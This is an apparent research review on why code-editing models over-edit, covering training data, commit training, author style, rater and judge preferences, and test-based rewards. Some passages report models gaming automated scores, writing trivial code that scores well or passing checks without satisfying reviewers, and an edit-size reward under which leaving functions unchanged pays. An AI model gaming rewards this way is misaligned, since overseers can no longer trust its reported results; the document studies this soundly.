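Public code does contain records of edits, because each commit on GitHub stores the old version of a file, the new version and a short message describing the change. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data of several open models. StarCoder's pretraining data included several gigabytes of commits. Its successor, StarCoder2, used pull requests and issue discussions instead of commits. DeepSeekCoder was trained on 2 trillion tokens of GitHub code and ordinary text.

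These figures are amounts, so they don't give the exact share of edits in any model's training. But they show that the share depends on what developers choose to include, because commits are not scarce. CommitPack, a public collection made from a 2016 snapshot of GitHub, holds 4 terabytes of them.

Most commits make poor training examples. Cassano and colleagues kept 22,602 of 56,025 Python commits that other researchers had already selected from CommitPack, and 24,129 of 416,792 more recent changes to Python files that they gathered themselves. After they removed duplicates, the combined set had 46,274 examples and 74 million tokens. DeepSeekCoder's pretraining data contained about 27,000 times as many tokens.

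Models usually see whole pieces of code even when they train on commits. StarCoder's format gives the old version, then the commit message, then the complete new version. A model trained on it still writes out all the code, though most of it is copied. Commits aren't minimal edits either. In the older half of Cassano and colleagues' data, the average message has about 10 tokens and the average change is about 197 characters, so a model may learn to change more than the message mentions.

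Newer models still appear to rely largely on whole-code output. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues) describes full-code generation as the prevalent way for models to edit, and reports that model training has largely overlooked the format of edits. CoditT5, a 2022 model cited in *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), instead had a pretraining objective that represented edits directly.

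So there is good reason to believe that pretraining consists mainly of whole files. Whether this causes over-editing is a separate question.

### Did training on commits reduce unneeded code?

Cassano and colleagues built the CanItEdit benchmark to measure how well models edit code. Eight programmers wrote 105 Python problems by hand, divided equally among bug fixes, new features and improvements to existing features. Each problem has two instructions, one detailed and one short, and hidden tests.

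They also measured unneeded code with a score called ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that the tests never execute, averaged over the answers that pass. Suppose a model adds an input check that raises an error. The tests run the line containing the condition, but if no test supplies a bad input, the line that raises the error never runs and counts as excess. If the model instead rewrites a working loop, the tests run every new line and the score stays at zero. ExcessCode therefore counts part of the defensive code a model adds and misses most rewrites of the data flow.

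The scale of the scores is also unclear, but they are probably percentages, because several are above 1 and a share cannot be. If so, even the worst models left only a few untested lines per hundred. Scores for bug fixes were especially low, at 0.05 for GPT-4 and between 0.00 and 0.11 for three models trained on commits.

Cassano and colleagues trained the pretrained DeepSeekCoder models, in three sizes, further on the commit data and called the results EditCoder. The model's input was the old code and the instruction, and only its predictions of the new code counted towards the loss (the error that training reduces). The new code included the lines that hadn't changed, so training was still mostly teaching the model to copy. In a side experiment with the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a smaller dataset, this restriction gave an ExcessCode of 0.26, against 0.43 when every token counted.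 The standard errors were 0.14 and 0.20, so the difference could be chance.

The table compares each pretrained model with EditCoder and with the instruction-tuned version that DeepSeekCoder's developers released. The figures are ExcessCode scores with standard errors.

| Size and instruction | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned | Trained on commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, detailed | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.32 ± 0.18 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
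| 1.3 billion, short | 2.79 ± 2.29 | 0.32 ± 0.13 | 0.20 ± 0.12 |
| 6.7 billion, detailed | 1.01 ± 0.42 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.17 |
| 6.7 billion, short | 1.25 ± 0.98 | 0.22 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.25 |
| 33 billion, detailed | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.36 ± 0.24 | 0.33 ± 0.21 |
| 33 billion, short | 0.62 ± 0.41 | 0.51 ± 0.34 | 0.27 ± 0.24 |

Unneeded code fell after commit training in all six comparisons, as the whole-file explanation predicts. But it also fell in all six after ordinary instruction tuning, and at 6.7 billion parameters the instruction-tuned model wrote less of it than the commit-trained one. None of the six differences between the pretrained models and EditCoder, the commit-trained model, is more than about one and a half times its standard error.

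The pretrained models' prompts also included a worked example before every task, in which the edit changed every line by adding a function, writing docstrings and renaming the variables. EditCoder's prompts had no example, so some of the pretrained models' excess may come from the example. When Cassano and colleagues sampled answers more randomly, the largest EditCoder scored 0.81 on detailed instructions, the highest of the ten models they ran that way.

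The gains in correctness from commit training are much clearer. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on detailed instructions rose from 32.6% to 48.3%. This experiment is only weak grade (b) evidence that the training also reduced unnecessary rewriting.

StarCoder and StarCoder2 allow a rough comparison of pretraining with and without commits, but the results don't consistently favour either. With detailed instructions, the version without commits had less excess at 15 billion parameters (0.36 against 1.55) and at 3 billion (0.91 against 1.22), but far more at 7 billion (1.47 against 0.43). The comparison is grade (c) evidence, and the two generations also differ in architecture, length of training and the prompts they received.

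CanItEdit is out of date, since its newest models are from early 2024. Later work on commits, such as *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits*, has mostly tested whether edits are correct, not how much code they change. Training on minimal fixes to planted bugs, covered in a later section, affects edit size much more than training on commits did in any of these experiments. So example answers can teach a model how much to change, at least when every example is minimal.

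### Following one model through its training

Instruction-tuned models produced less unneeded code than their pretrained versions in both the DeepSeekCoder family and StarCoder, a second family that Cassano and colleagues tested. If instruction tuning taught models to over-edit, the tuned models should have produced more. On detailed instructions, ExcessCode was 1.55 for the pretrained StarCoder with 15 billion parameters, 0.56 after additional training on Python files, and 0.12 for OctoCoder, a version tuned to follow instructions. The order was the same on short instructions.

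This is evidence against a simple version of the instruction-tuning explanation, but it is not strong. ExcessCode does not detect complete rewrites that the tests execute, the behaviour that problem-and-solution data would be most likely to teach. OctoCoder also passed slightly fewer tasks than the model it came from. The instruction data for the DeepSeekCoder models are undisclosed and may include many edits.

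Another result from Cassano and colleagues supports the instruction-tuning explanation, at least for skill. They had models write functions from descriptions and repair faulty functions, using the same 164 short Python problems for both tasks. The smallest instruction-tuned DeepSeekCoder wrote 62.4% of the functions correctly but repaired only 9.1%. EditCoder, trained from the same pretrained model on commits, wrote 28.3% and repaired 24.3%. Training examples evidently determine whether a small model becomes good at writing functions or at repairing them. The repair scores measure only correctness, not how much code the models rewrote, so this is grade (b) evidence about a related outcome.

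Developers may also have had little reason to collect editing examples in proportion to demand. Cassano and colleagues found that, in a public set of chatbot conversations, 831 of the 4,188 containing code (about a fifth) included a request for an edit. Reports on open models rarely give the fraction of instruction data that was for editing. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) reports that a model not specifically tuned for editing passed 39.0% of CanItEdit tasks. A pretrained 7-billion-parameter model from the CodeQwen1.5 family passed 38.4%, so general instruction tuning appears to have added little editing skill in that case.

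Neither that work nor *Granite Code Models* (2024), on IBM's open code models, shows how the amount of excess code changes from one training stage to the next. *Granite Code Models* reports ExcessCode only for the instruction-tuned models, which scored between 0.25 and 0.30 on detailed instructions. For the pretrained versions, it reports pass rates on bug fixing. At 8 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 29.6% to 40.4% with instruction tuning.

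The 2026 studies of over-editing described so far use better measures, but they tested models only after instruction tuning or later stages. This evidence therefore lacks a measurement of excess edit distance at each training stage of one open model. Such a measurement would take little compute compared with training a model, and it would show whether over-editing is present from the start or appears later.

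Comparisons between related finished models are a partial substitute. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B had an excess of 0.267 with reasoning off and 0.182 with reasoning on, with the same weights in both settings. Its July 2025 successors scored 0.304 without reasoning and 0.188 with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its V3 model, both built on the same pretrained model, scored 0.232 and 0.201 respectively. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the ordinary version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a precision of 56.6%, and the reasoning version had 51.7%.

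Pretraining can't explain differences between two settings of the same weights, or between two models built on the same base. The figures for excess edits cover only successful repairs, so some of those differences may also arise because the settings or models solved different tasks. The differences are grade (c) evidence that pretraining doesn't by itself determine how much a model over-edits.

### Pretraining also teaches copying

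Another difficulty for the whole-file explanation is that learning to predict the next token teaches a model to copy as well as to write new code. Source files are repetitive. A function defined at the top appears by name further down, and test files contain long runs of nearly identical lines. To predict such text well, a model has to reproduce what is already there. Many code models are also trained to fill a gap in the middle of a file, which means writing only the missing piece.

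Fully trained models can clearly copy code. Zhu and colleagues collected repairs with no unnecessary changes, and each one reproduces almost the whole function token for token. A lack of copying ability therefore can't be the main reason strong models over-edit. If training on whole files explains over-editing, it must be because models that can copy still sometimes write a different token from the one in the original code.

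When a model reprints a whole function, a small chance of changing each token adds up quickly. If the model copies each token correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it copies all n tokens correctly with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the chance of copying a 100-token function exactly is about 37%. If p is 0.999, the chance is about 90% for 100 tokens and 67% for 400 tokens.

Real tokens are not independent, and this probably makes the problem worse. If a model renames a variable, it must use the new name in every later line that refers to the variable, and its ability to copy then spreads the new name instead of the old one. One change near the top can therefore lead to many edits. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, precision fell as the buggy programs got longer. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because longer programs may also be harder to understand.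 None of these studies measured where the first unnecessary change occurs or how later ones follow from it, so the mechanism is grade (d).

If the habit comes from training on whole files and finished functions, a model should depart from the original most often where it would have written something else. It should therefore change its own code less than code in an unfamiliar style.

### Code that another model wrote

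Zhong and colleagues tested whether a model makes larger changes to code that a different model wrote than to its own. Ordinary editing benchmarks can't test this, because each task has one fixed piece of starting code.

They began with merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) from open-source projects written in Rust, and split each one into changes to single functions. Five models then wrote their own version of each function as it stood before the change. The models were Qwen3.5 35B, GPT-OSS 20B, Olmo3 7B, Olmo3.1 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each was given the function's signature, a description and the surrounding code, but not the developer's version.

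If the first draft failed its tests, the model had several rounds to repair it. In these rounds, one copy of the model saw the developer's function and wrote a plan in plain language, and another copy carried out the plan without seeing that function. Zhong and colleagues threw out versions that overlapped by more than half with the developer's code, to exclude memorised solutions and borrowed style.

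Finally, every model applied the original pull request's change to every version, including its own. Olmo3 7B, for example, edited a function written by Qwen3.5 and renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`, which was not part of the request.

This design keeps the requested change the same and varies who wrote the starting code. Some tasks lead every model to change more, so Zhong and colleagues scored each edit only against the other models' edits to the same code. They counted the changed characters after standardising the formatting and removing comments, then gave the smallest of the five models' edits a score of 0 and the largest a score of 1.

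The table shows the average scores. Each row is the model doing the editing, and each column is the model that wrote the code.

| Editor | Qwen3.5's code | GPT-OSS's code | Olmo3 7B's code | Olmo3.1's code | Haiku's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
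| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The four open models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Both exceptions involved Olmo3 7B. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern, and Zhong and colleagues leave the reason open.

Zhong and colleagues report that models edit their own code "up to 14% less". That is the largest gap in the table, between Qwen3.5's score of 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on Olmo3 7B's. The gap is 14 points on a scale from the smallest edit to the largest, not 14% fewer changed characters. The average gap across all 16 comparisons is about 5 points. Differences between editors are much larger, with Olmo3 7B scoring around 0.6 on almost everything, so a model's general tendency to rewrite matters more than whose code it is editing.

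The design doesn't fully separate style from difficulty. Each model successfully wrote a different set of functions, so the editing tasks differ depending on which model wrote the code. Olmo3 7B contributed only 79 tasks and Qwen3.5 contributed 603. All five models also passed the tests least often when editing Haiku's functions, which suggests that those tasks were harder. With Haiku's code left out, the open models still edited their own code less in 11 of 12 comparisons, four of them significant, so the difficulty of Haiku's tasks doesn't explain the whole pattern.

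The scores also include edits that failed the tests. Strictly speaking, over-editing applies only to working code, and Olmo3 7B passed just 12% to 24% of its tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also did not vary style directly, for instance by changing only the variable names in a function. But in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, as described earlier, precision rose slightly after a language model reworded the reference solutions, which fits the style explanation. The rewording may have brought the code closer to what the tested models would write, so they changed less of it. Overall, the evidence that unfamiliar style leads to larger edits is grade (b), because the researchers changed the author with fair controls but did not separate style from other differences between authors.

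### Training one model to leave other models' code alone

Zhong and colleagues then tried to stop this habit with reinforcement learning. They trained Olmo3 7B, the model that edited most heavily, on 355 tasks editing functions written by Qwen3.5. The reward multiplies a score for the size of the edit by a score for whether the code works.

For the size score, they first compute the magnitude of an edit:

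magnitude = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

The size score then compares the model's edit with the one the human developer made:

size score = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's magnitude / developer's magnitude)

The other score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for passing the tests it passed before, and up to 0.4 for passing the tests that require the new behaviour.

Suppose the developer changed 49 characters on one line, an edit with a magnitude of 100. A model that makes a working edit of the same size gets a reward of about 0.75. If the model changes 199 characters over four lines, the edit's magnitude is 1,000 and the reward falls to about 0.23, even though the code works just as well.

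Under this formula, a model that returns the function untouched gets almost the full size score, and its reward is about 0.6 if the code still builds and passes its old tests. That can be higher than the reward for a correct edit more than about twice the size of the developer's. After training, 19.9% of the model's answers were unchanged functions. Most of those no longer built because the rest of the project had changed, so the actual incentive to do nothing was weaker than this calculation suggests. Zhong and colleagues also found that the trained model sometimes failed to apply a required rename throughout a function.

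Even so, its edits became much smaller. When the model was rescored against a larger pool of editors, its average score fell from 0.45–0.54 to 0.15–0.24, depending on which model wrote the code. Much of the drop comes from failed attempts becoming smaller. On tasks the model solved both before and after training, its average edit fell from 93 characters to 74 for Qwen3.5's functions and from 157 to 106 for GPT-OSS's, but stayed level for Olmo3.1's, at 94 and 96. The share of tasks passing all tests fell from 24.1% to 20.3% for Olmo3 7B's own code and rose for the other four models' code.

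A stricter prompt, which told the untrained model to leave names, control flow and error handling alone wherever possible, did far less. The size of the model's edits barely changed, and it rose for two of the five authors. Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompting can't solve the problem, but they tried this prompt on only one small model.

The training reduced Olmo3 7B's edits to its own code about as much as its edits to other models' code. It seems to have taught the model to change less in general, without specifically targeting a preference for its own style. This experiment is grade (b) evidence as a test of a remedy.

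### Which stage teaches a model its style?

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models have different styles because developers train them on different data and with different later objectives. Their experiment can't separate the two causes because it tested only models that had finished training. The claim that whole-file pretraining taught these styles and the claim that instruction tuning did are therefore both grade (d).

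The two Olmo models, both from the Allen Institute for AI, are the only pair in the study from one family. Olmo3.1 scored 0.25 on its own code and 0.27 on Olmo3 7B's, and Olmo3 7B scored 0.60 on its own code and 0.59 on Olmo3.1's. Neither difference is significant, which is weak evidence that related training gives models a similar style. But the two share both kinds of training, and one pair could look alike by chance, especially since Olmo3 7B made its smallest edits to Haiku's code.

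Researchers could use Olmo to test whether models learn to rewrite too much code from whole files, because the Allen Institute publishes Olmo's training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They could give the same buggy functions to the pretrained, instruction-tuned and final versions and measure each version's excess edit distance. If the pretrained version already rewrote heavily, whole files would be the most likely cause. If the rewriting appeared only later, the cause would be the examples or rewards that developers added after pretraining.

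## Do raters reward visible improvement?

Preference training comes after pretraining, so it could add a rewriting habit that pretraining did not create. If raters, human or model, tend to pick the answer that visibly does more, the model may learn to do more even when the user wanted a small fix.

Researchers have often found that reward models and model judges favour longer text. There is less evidence on code, and some of it suggests the opposite, since developers who compare two working repairs find the smaller one easier to review. Nobody appears to have trained a model on raters' choices and then measured the size of its edits, so the hypothesis is only grade (d).

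### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Developers first collect pairs of answers to the same request, along with a record of which answer the rater preferred. They then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

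Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring answer wins more often as the gap grows. In the last step, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, use the same formula but train directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

Training on raters' choices can amplify a weak preference. Suppose raters compare two correct repairs of the same function, one of them longer because it also checks its inputs, and choose the longer one 55% of the time. To match that rate, the reward model must score the longer repair higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

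Training does not simply copy the 55%. Developers commonly maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight on that penalty, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For a model that wrote short and long repairs equally often before training, the outcome depends heavily on β:

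| Weight on staying close to the original model (β) | Share of long repairs after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

A reward model can also extend raters' preference for visible improvement to answers that no rater has seen. If it learns to add 0.20 to the score for each extra block of checks, a repair with five extra blocks scores 1.0 more than one without them. The formula then predicts that raters would choose the longer repair 73% of the time, even if they would find it absurd.

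Raters' preference for correct answers limits this effect. If they choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 90% of the time, correctness adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to an answer's score, eleven times as much as one block of checks adds. A model trained on these scores would gain little by risking an error to add a check, but the longer of two correct answers would still score higher. Over-edited code can still work, so this kind of bias could cause over-editing without lowering the pass rate.

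Models have learned to exploit imperfect scores for code in other ways. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found that optimising a single automated quality score encourages models to game it. Some models learned to write trivial code that scored well, and some fixes passed the analysis tool's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers.

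### Length bias in text

The evidence for length bias began with ordinary chat answers. Kadam describes early work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that gains in reward came largely from longer responses and traced this to the reward models. *AudioJudge* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, which found that both people and model judges prefer longer answers when the content is otherwise equal. In its own test on spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, every model judge preferred the longer ones. Methods without a separate reward model also show length bias. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites a formal analysis in which standard direct preference optimisation confused the length of an explanation with its quality.

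Newer reward models are not all biased in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school-level maths problems, measuring how often each one scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
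| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did much better when the correct answer was long. The other four did better when it was short, so training on their scores might even shorten answers.

Model judges also differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones overall. All five chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time when it was more complete, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked it down when the extra length was filler.

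Padding is harder to tell from completeness in code than in prose. A careful judge might think an extra input check makes an answer more complete, so a judge that has learned to penalise wordy prose could still reward defensive code.

None of these measurements involved edits to existing code. Chat answers about code usually include an explanation, so a bias towards length could lengthen the explanation without changing the code. Evidence on whether models write too much code from scratch is mixed. Kadam cites a benchmark in which agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and a comparison in which models' solutions were shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated. If raters had simply taught models to write more, models' code should have been longer in both comparisons.

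### What people and model judges prefer in code

Experienced programmers differ in how much they like elaborate code. In Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues' *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 experts rated 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option. One pair contained the same Fibonacci function with few comments and with many. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and the other two preferred the sparse one. In a separate survey of 25 software engineers, respondents said the importance of these qualities depends on company and project requirements.

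Most of the model judges that Mokhova and colleagues tested gave extreme ratings, while the experts' ratings were more balanced. But a strong rating from a model doesn't necessarily reflect a strong preference. Many models favoured an answer because of its position, and Qwen3-8B never kept its preference for the same answer when the researchers swapped the order. This bias would mostly cancel out in training data if developers showed every pair in both orders.

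Superficial features of code can also sway a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that renaming variables made model judges more favourable in 80% of the cases tested, with an average shift of 4.3 percentage points. This may be one reason models rename things nobody asked them to rename. Making code look more complex also shifted their results, by 3.1 points on average, but in no consistent direction. The judges evaluated finished code, so the study doesn't establish whether they would favour the same features in an edit.

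*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) instead assumes that people prefer concise code with fewer separate paths. Labelling training pairs on this assumption would train a model away from over-editing. But this is the study's premise, not a measurement of what raters choose.

People who vote on code often judge the running program, which can reward added features more than small edits. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected votes on pairs of generated programs that voters could run. To check the votes, two experts relabelled 470 conversations, running every program and taking up to ten minutes for each comparison. They agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of the original votes. The votes therefore seem reliable, but they concern what a new program does when someone uses it. Zhu and colleagues found unrequested plot legends and grids in the large repairs they examined. A voter who only ran the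 program would notice these additions at once but would not see how many lines of the old code had changed.

### Votes on edits

Developers have also voted on changes to their own code. For *EDIT-Bench* (2025), Chi, Chen and colleagues built an extension for the VS Code editor. A developer highlights some code and types an instruction, the extension shows edits from two models, and the developer picks one. The researchers collected 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users. The median highlighted region was 138 tokens, in files of about 4,500. Instructions were often as brief as "fix this" or a pasted error message.

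Chi and colleagues turned some of these requests into a benchmark that scores models only by tests and doesn't measure the size of their edits. They also removed trivial requests, such as adding a single parameter, and purely stylistic ones. Excessive changes would have been easiest to see in these requests.

Preference data might mislead a model about how to edit code. Chi and colleagues compared the benchmark's scores with rankings on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chat answers. The correlation across 30 models was only 0.11, although an estimate from so few models is imprecise. The researchers suggest this is partly because most coding questions on Chatbot Arena contain no code, so voters there mostly judge programs written from scratch.

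This suggests that the hypothesis could hold even if the raters make no mistake. Input checks and clear structure are reasonable to reward in a new program. A model trained mostly on votes about new programs could apply the same preferences when asked to repair one line. It would then act as though its job were to write a robust program, which is how Zhu and colleagues describe over-editing. Nobody has tested this. Testing it would require training separately on votes about new code and votes about edits.

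In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared developers with 13 model judges. They used the votes on edits, along with votes on chat answers and on code completions, which are short suggestions that appear as a programmer types. A model listed ways in which paired answers differed, such as error handling, and human annotators added criteria of their own. A model then marked which answer did better on each criterion. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's choices, and compared the weights for each criterion.

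In chat, developers preferred shorter explanations than the judges did. In edits, developers expected precise changes, and the judges more often gave too little weight to clarity. In one editing example, the judge chose the answer with more error handling, and the developer chose the one with more comments. One example can't establish a general pattern, but training a model on the judge's preference would teach it to over-edit.

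A language model can be trained on choices made by a model judge instead of a person, but the judges that Mittal and colleagues tested were poor substitutes for people in judging edits. When a judge's verdict stayed the same after the researchers swapped the two answers, the best judge agreed with the developer only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-5 agreed 53.4% of the time, and two dedicated reward models agreed 47.0% and 45.8% of the time. On 30 shared examples, even the majority vote of a group of human annotators matched the original user's choice only 66.7% of the time, so choices between edits are partly personal.

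Mittal and colleagues measured the distance between the two candidate answers, which had a median of 9 lines, but did not report how far each candidate was from the original code. Their results therefore don't show whether developers or judges preferred the smaller change.

### Developers who compared repairs side by side

The strongest evidence against a general preference for larger edits is the comparison described earlier, in which three developers judged 100 pairs of working repairs for Zhu and colleagues. The developers had five to ten years of experience and did not know which models had written the patches or how they scored. The researchers balanced the order in which the patches appeared.

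The researchers asked raters which patch was easier to review and which more faithfully preserved the original implementation. The majority's choice had the lower excess edit distance 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. All three raters gave the same answer on 77 pairs for ease of review and 89 for faithfulness. Added cognitive complexity, which measures extra branching, matched the majority only 72.7% and 69.2% of the time.

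The faithfulness figure adds little, because a patch that changes fewer tokens preserves more of the original almost by definition. The ease-of-review figure is more informative, because a longer patch with clearer names or structure could have been easier to follow.

However, neither question was about which patch the developer preferred or would accept. A developer might find a one-line fix easier to review and still prefer a longer patch that also guards against missing values. The sample was small, and the researchers knew the volunteer annotators personally. The result shows that experienced developers notice the drawbacks of a large patch when asked about them, but not how they would vote if asked only which answer was better.

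Studies of code review support the same point. Goel and colleagues cite research in which reviewers favoured small, focused changes and took longer to review large ones, and in which the size of a change predicted defects.

### Maintainers who would have to merge the patch

A maintainer decides which changes enter a project and is responsible for them afterwards. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (10 March 2026), the research organisation METR studied how maintainers judge patches written by AI. Four active maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and that were already merged into those projects. Nobody told them which patches came from a model.

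The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treated 68% as the best achievable rate, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the model patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did.

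Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not correctly resolve the issue, or it contained bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch touched unrelated code and caused a failure there.
- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.

Excessive changes could lead to a rejection for either of the last two reasons. But METR didn't count verbosity separately from other quality faults or analyse whether larger patches fared worse, so nobody can tell how many rejections resulted from over-editing. Many were unrelated to it. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised in its report on the study that many rejected patches failed to fix the underlying problem.

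Other details make the study more relevant to over-editing. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told maintainers to ignore the usual requirements for tests, so neither should explain many of the complaints about quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in edit size, with GPT-5 making some of the largest repairs. This parallel is grade (c) evidence at best, because the two studies used different tasks and the models differ in many other ways.

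The rejections also don't prove that models can't write acceptable patches. METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback. It also suggests that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that a project normally runs, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

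### Why a chat rater and a maintainer might disagree

A person rating chat answers usually sees two complete replies. To notice unrequested changes, the rater would have to compare each reply with the original code line by line. Without that comparison, a function with added input checks and helper functions can look more thorough than one nearly identical to the original. A maintainer sees the same answer as a diff with 60 new lines to read.

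Raters also don't have to maintain the code they choose, so it is reasonable for them to prefer an extra check that might prevent an error. The maintainer has to understand every added branch, keep it working and explain it to later contributors. The maintainer may also know that another part of the program already checks the input, or that the project handles errors differently.

This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it by showing the same people the same pair of answers in both forms. The developers who voted on edits in *EDIT-Bench* were somewhere in between, since they were changing their own files and would have to keep the result, but voted in the middle of other work and without a formal review. They wanted precise changes, which suggests that owning the code matters, though they may also differ from chat voters in other ways.

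### The missing link between votes and edit size

To link raters' choices to over-editing, a study would need to let raters choose freely between edits to existing code and record the size of each edit. None of the main studies of human judgment does both.

| Study | What people judged | What they decided | Size of edit from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokhova and colleagues | Pairs of new solutions | Which they preferred | Not applicable |
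| *BigCodeArena* | Pairs of new programs | Which they preferred | Not applicable |
| Chi and colleagues | Pairs of edits to their own code | Which to accept | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pairs of working repairs | Which was easier to review and more faithful | Measured |
| METR | Single pull requests | Whether to merge | Not analysed |

The votes behind *EDIT-Bench* could fill much of this gap. The extension recorded the original code, both edits and the developer's choice wherever privacy settings allowed it. Researchers could measure how much each edit changed the original and check whether developers tended to choose the larger edit when both worked. A preference for larger edits would support the hypothesis, but showing that it causes over-editing would require training a model on those votes and measuring its edits. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on pairs of repairs, but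 they labelled the smallest working repair as the better one, so their experiment tests a remedy for over-editing, not what raters prefer.

The instructions companies give their raters would also be useful evidence. If a company told raters to prefer the smallest sufficient change, the hypothesis would be much weaker for its models. None of these studies uses them, and Kadam notes that researchers have not directly studied how length bias in preference training affects code quality.

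Preference training could in principle explain why companies' models differ so much, because each company chooses its own raters, instructions and judges. Claude Sonnet 4 offers a small hint of this. It preferred concise answers as a judge, and it made smaller edits than average when Zhu and colleagues had it repair functions. But GPT-4o also marked down filler as a judge, and all the OpenAI models in that test made unusually large edits. Even if a model's preferences as a judge perfectly matched the size of its edits, this would not establish the cause, because the same training could have produced both.

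## Do rewards for passing tests favour broad changes?

A test-based reward needs no raters and gives every working repair the same score, whatever its size. Such a reward could permit the large edits a model already tends to make, or it could make the model rewrite more than it did before training.

Controlled experiments give strong evidence that test-based rewards permit large edits, but mixed evidence that they encourage them. In one experiment, two small models made far fewer minimal repairs after training on correctness alone. Two other experiments found no clear sign of larger edits on unfamiliar bugs.

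### When a larger edit earns more reward

A larger edit earns more reward only if it makes the tests more likely to pass. Suppose a model attempts the smallest fix it can find, and that attempt passes with probability p. The model then adds an extra edit, such as an input check or a rewritten loop. With probability a, the extra edit rescues an attempt that would have failed. With probability b, it breaks an attempt that would have passed. The chance of passing with the extra edit is

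p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the extra edit changes the expected reward by

change = (1 − p)a − pb

Extra edits can rescue a failing attempt. A model that hasn't found the bug can still remove it by rewriting the whole function from its description, and an added check may happen to handle an input that the tests include. Extra edits can also break a working attempt by changing an output or error that the tests expect. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the balance between rescues and breakages shifts.

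| Situation | p | a | b | Change in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model often misses the bug | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.016 |
| The model usually fixes the bug | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.008 |
| The extra edit never affects the result | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden tests make extra edits pay more often | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.02 | +0.046 |
| Regression tests catch more damage | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.005 |

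When a and b are both zero, the reward neither favours nor discourages large edits, so how much the model changes depends on its earlier habits. When a is 0.10 and b is 0.02, the extra edit raises the expected reward only while p is below a/(a + b), or about 0.83. Test-based rewards should therefore favour large edits most strongly on tasks that a model often fails, and this effect should fade or reverse as the model improves.

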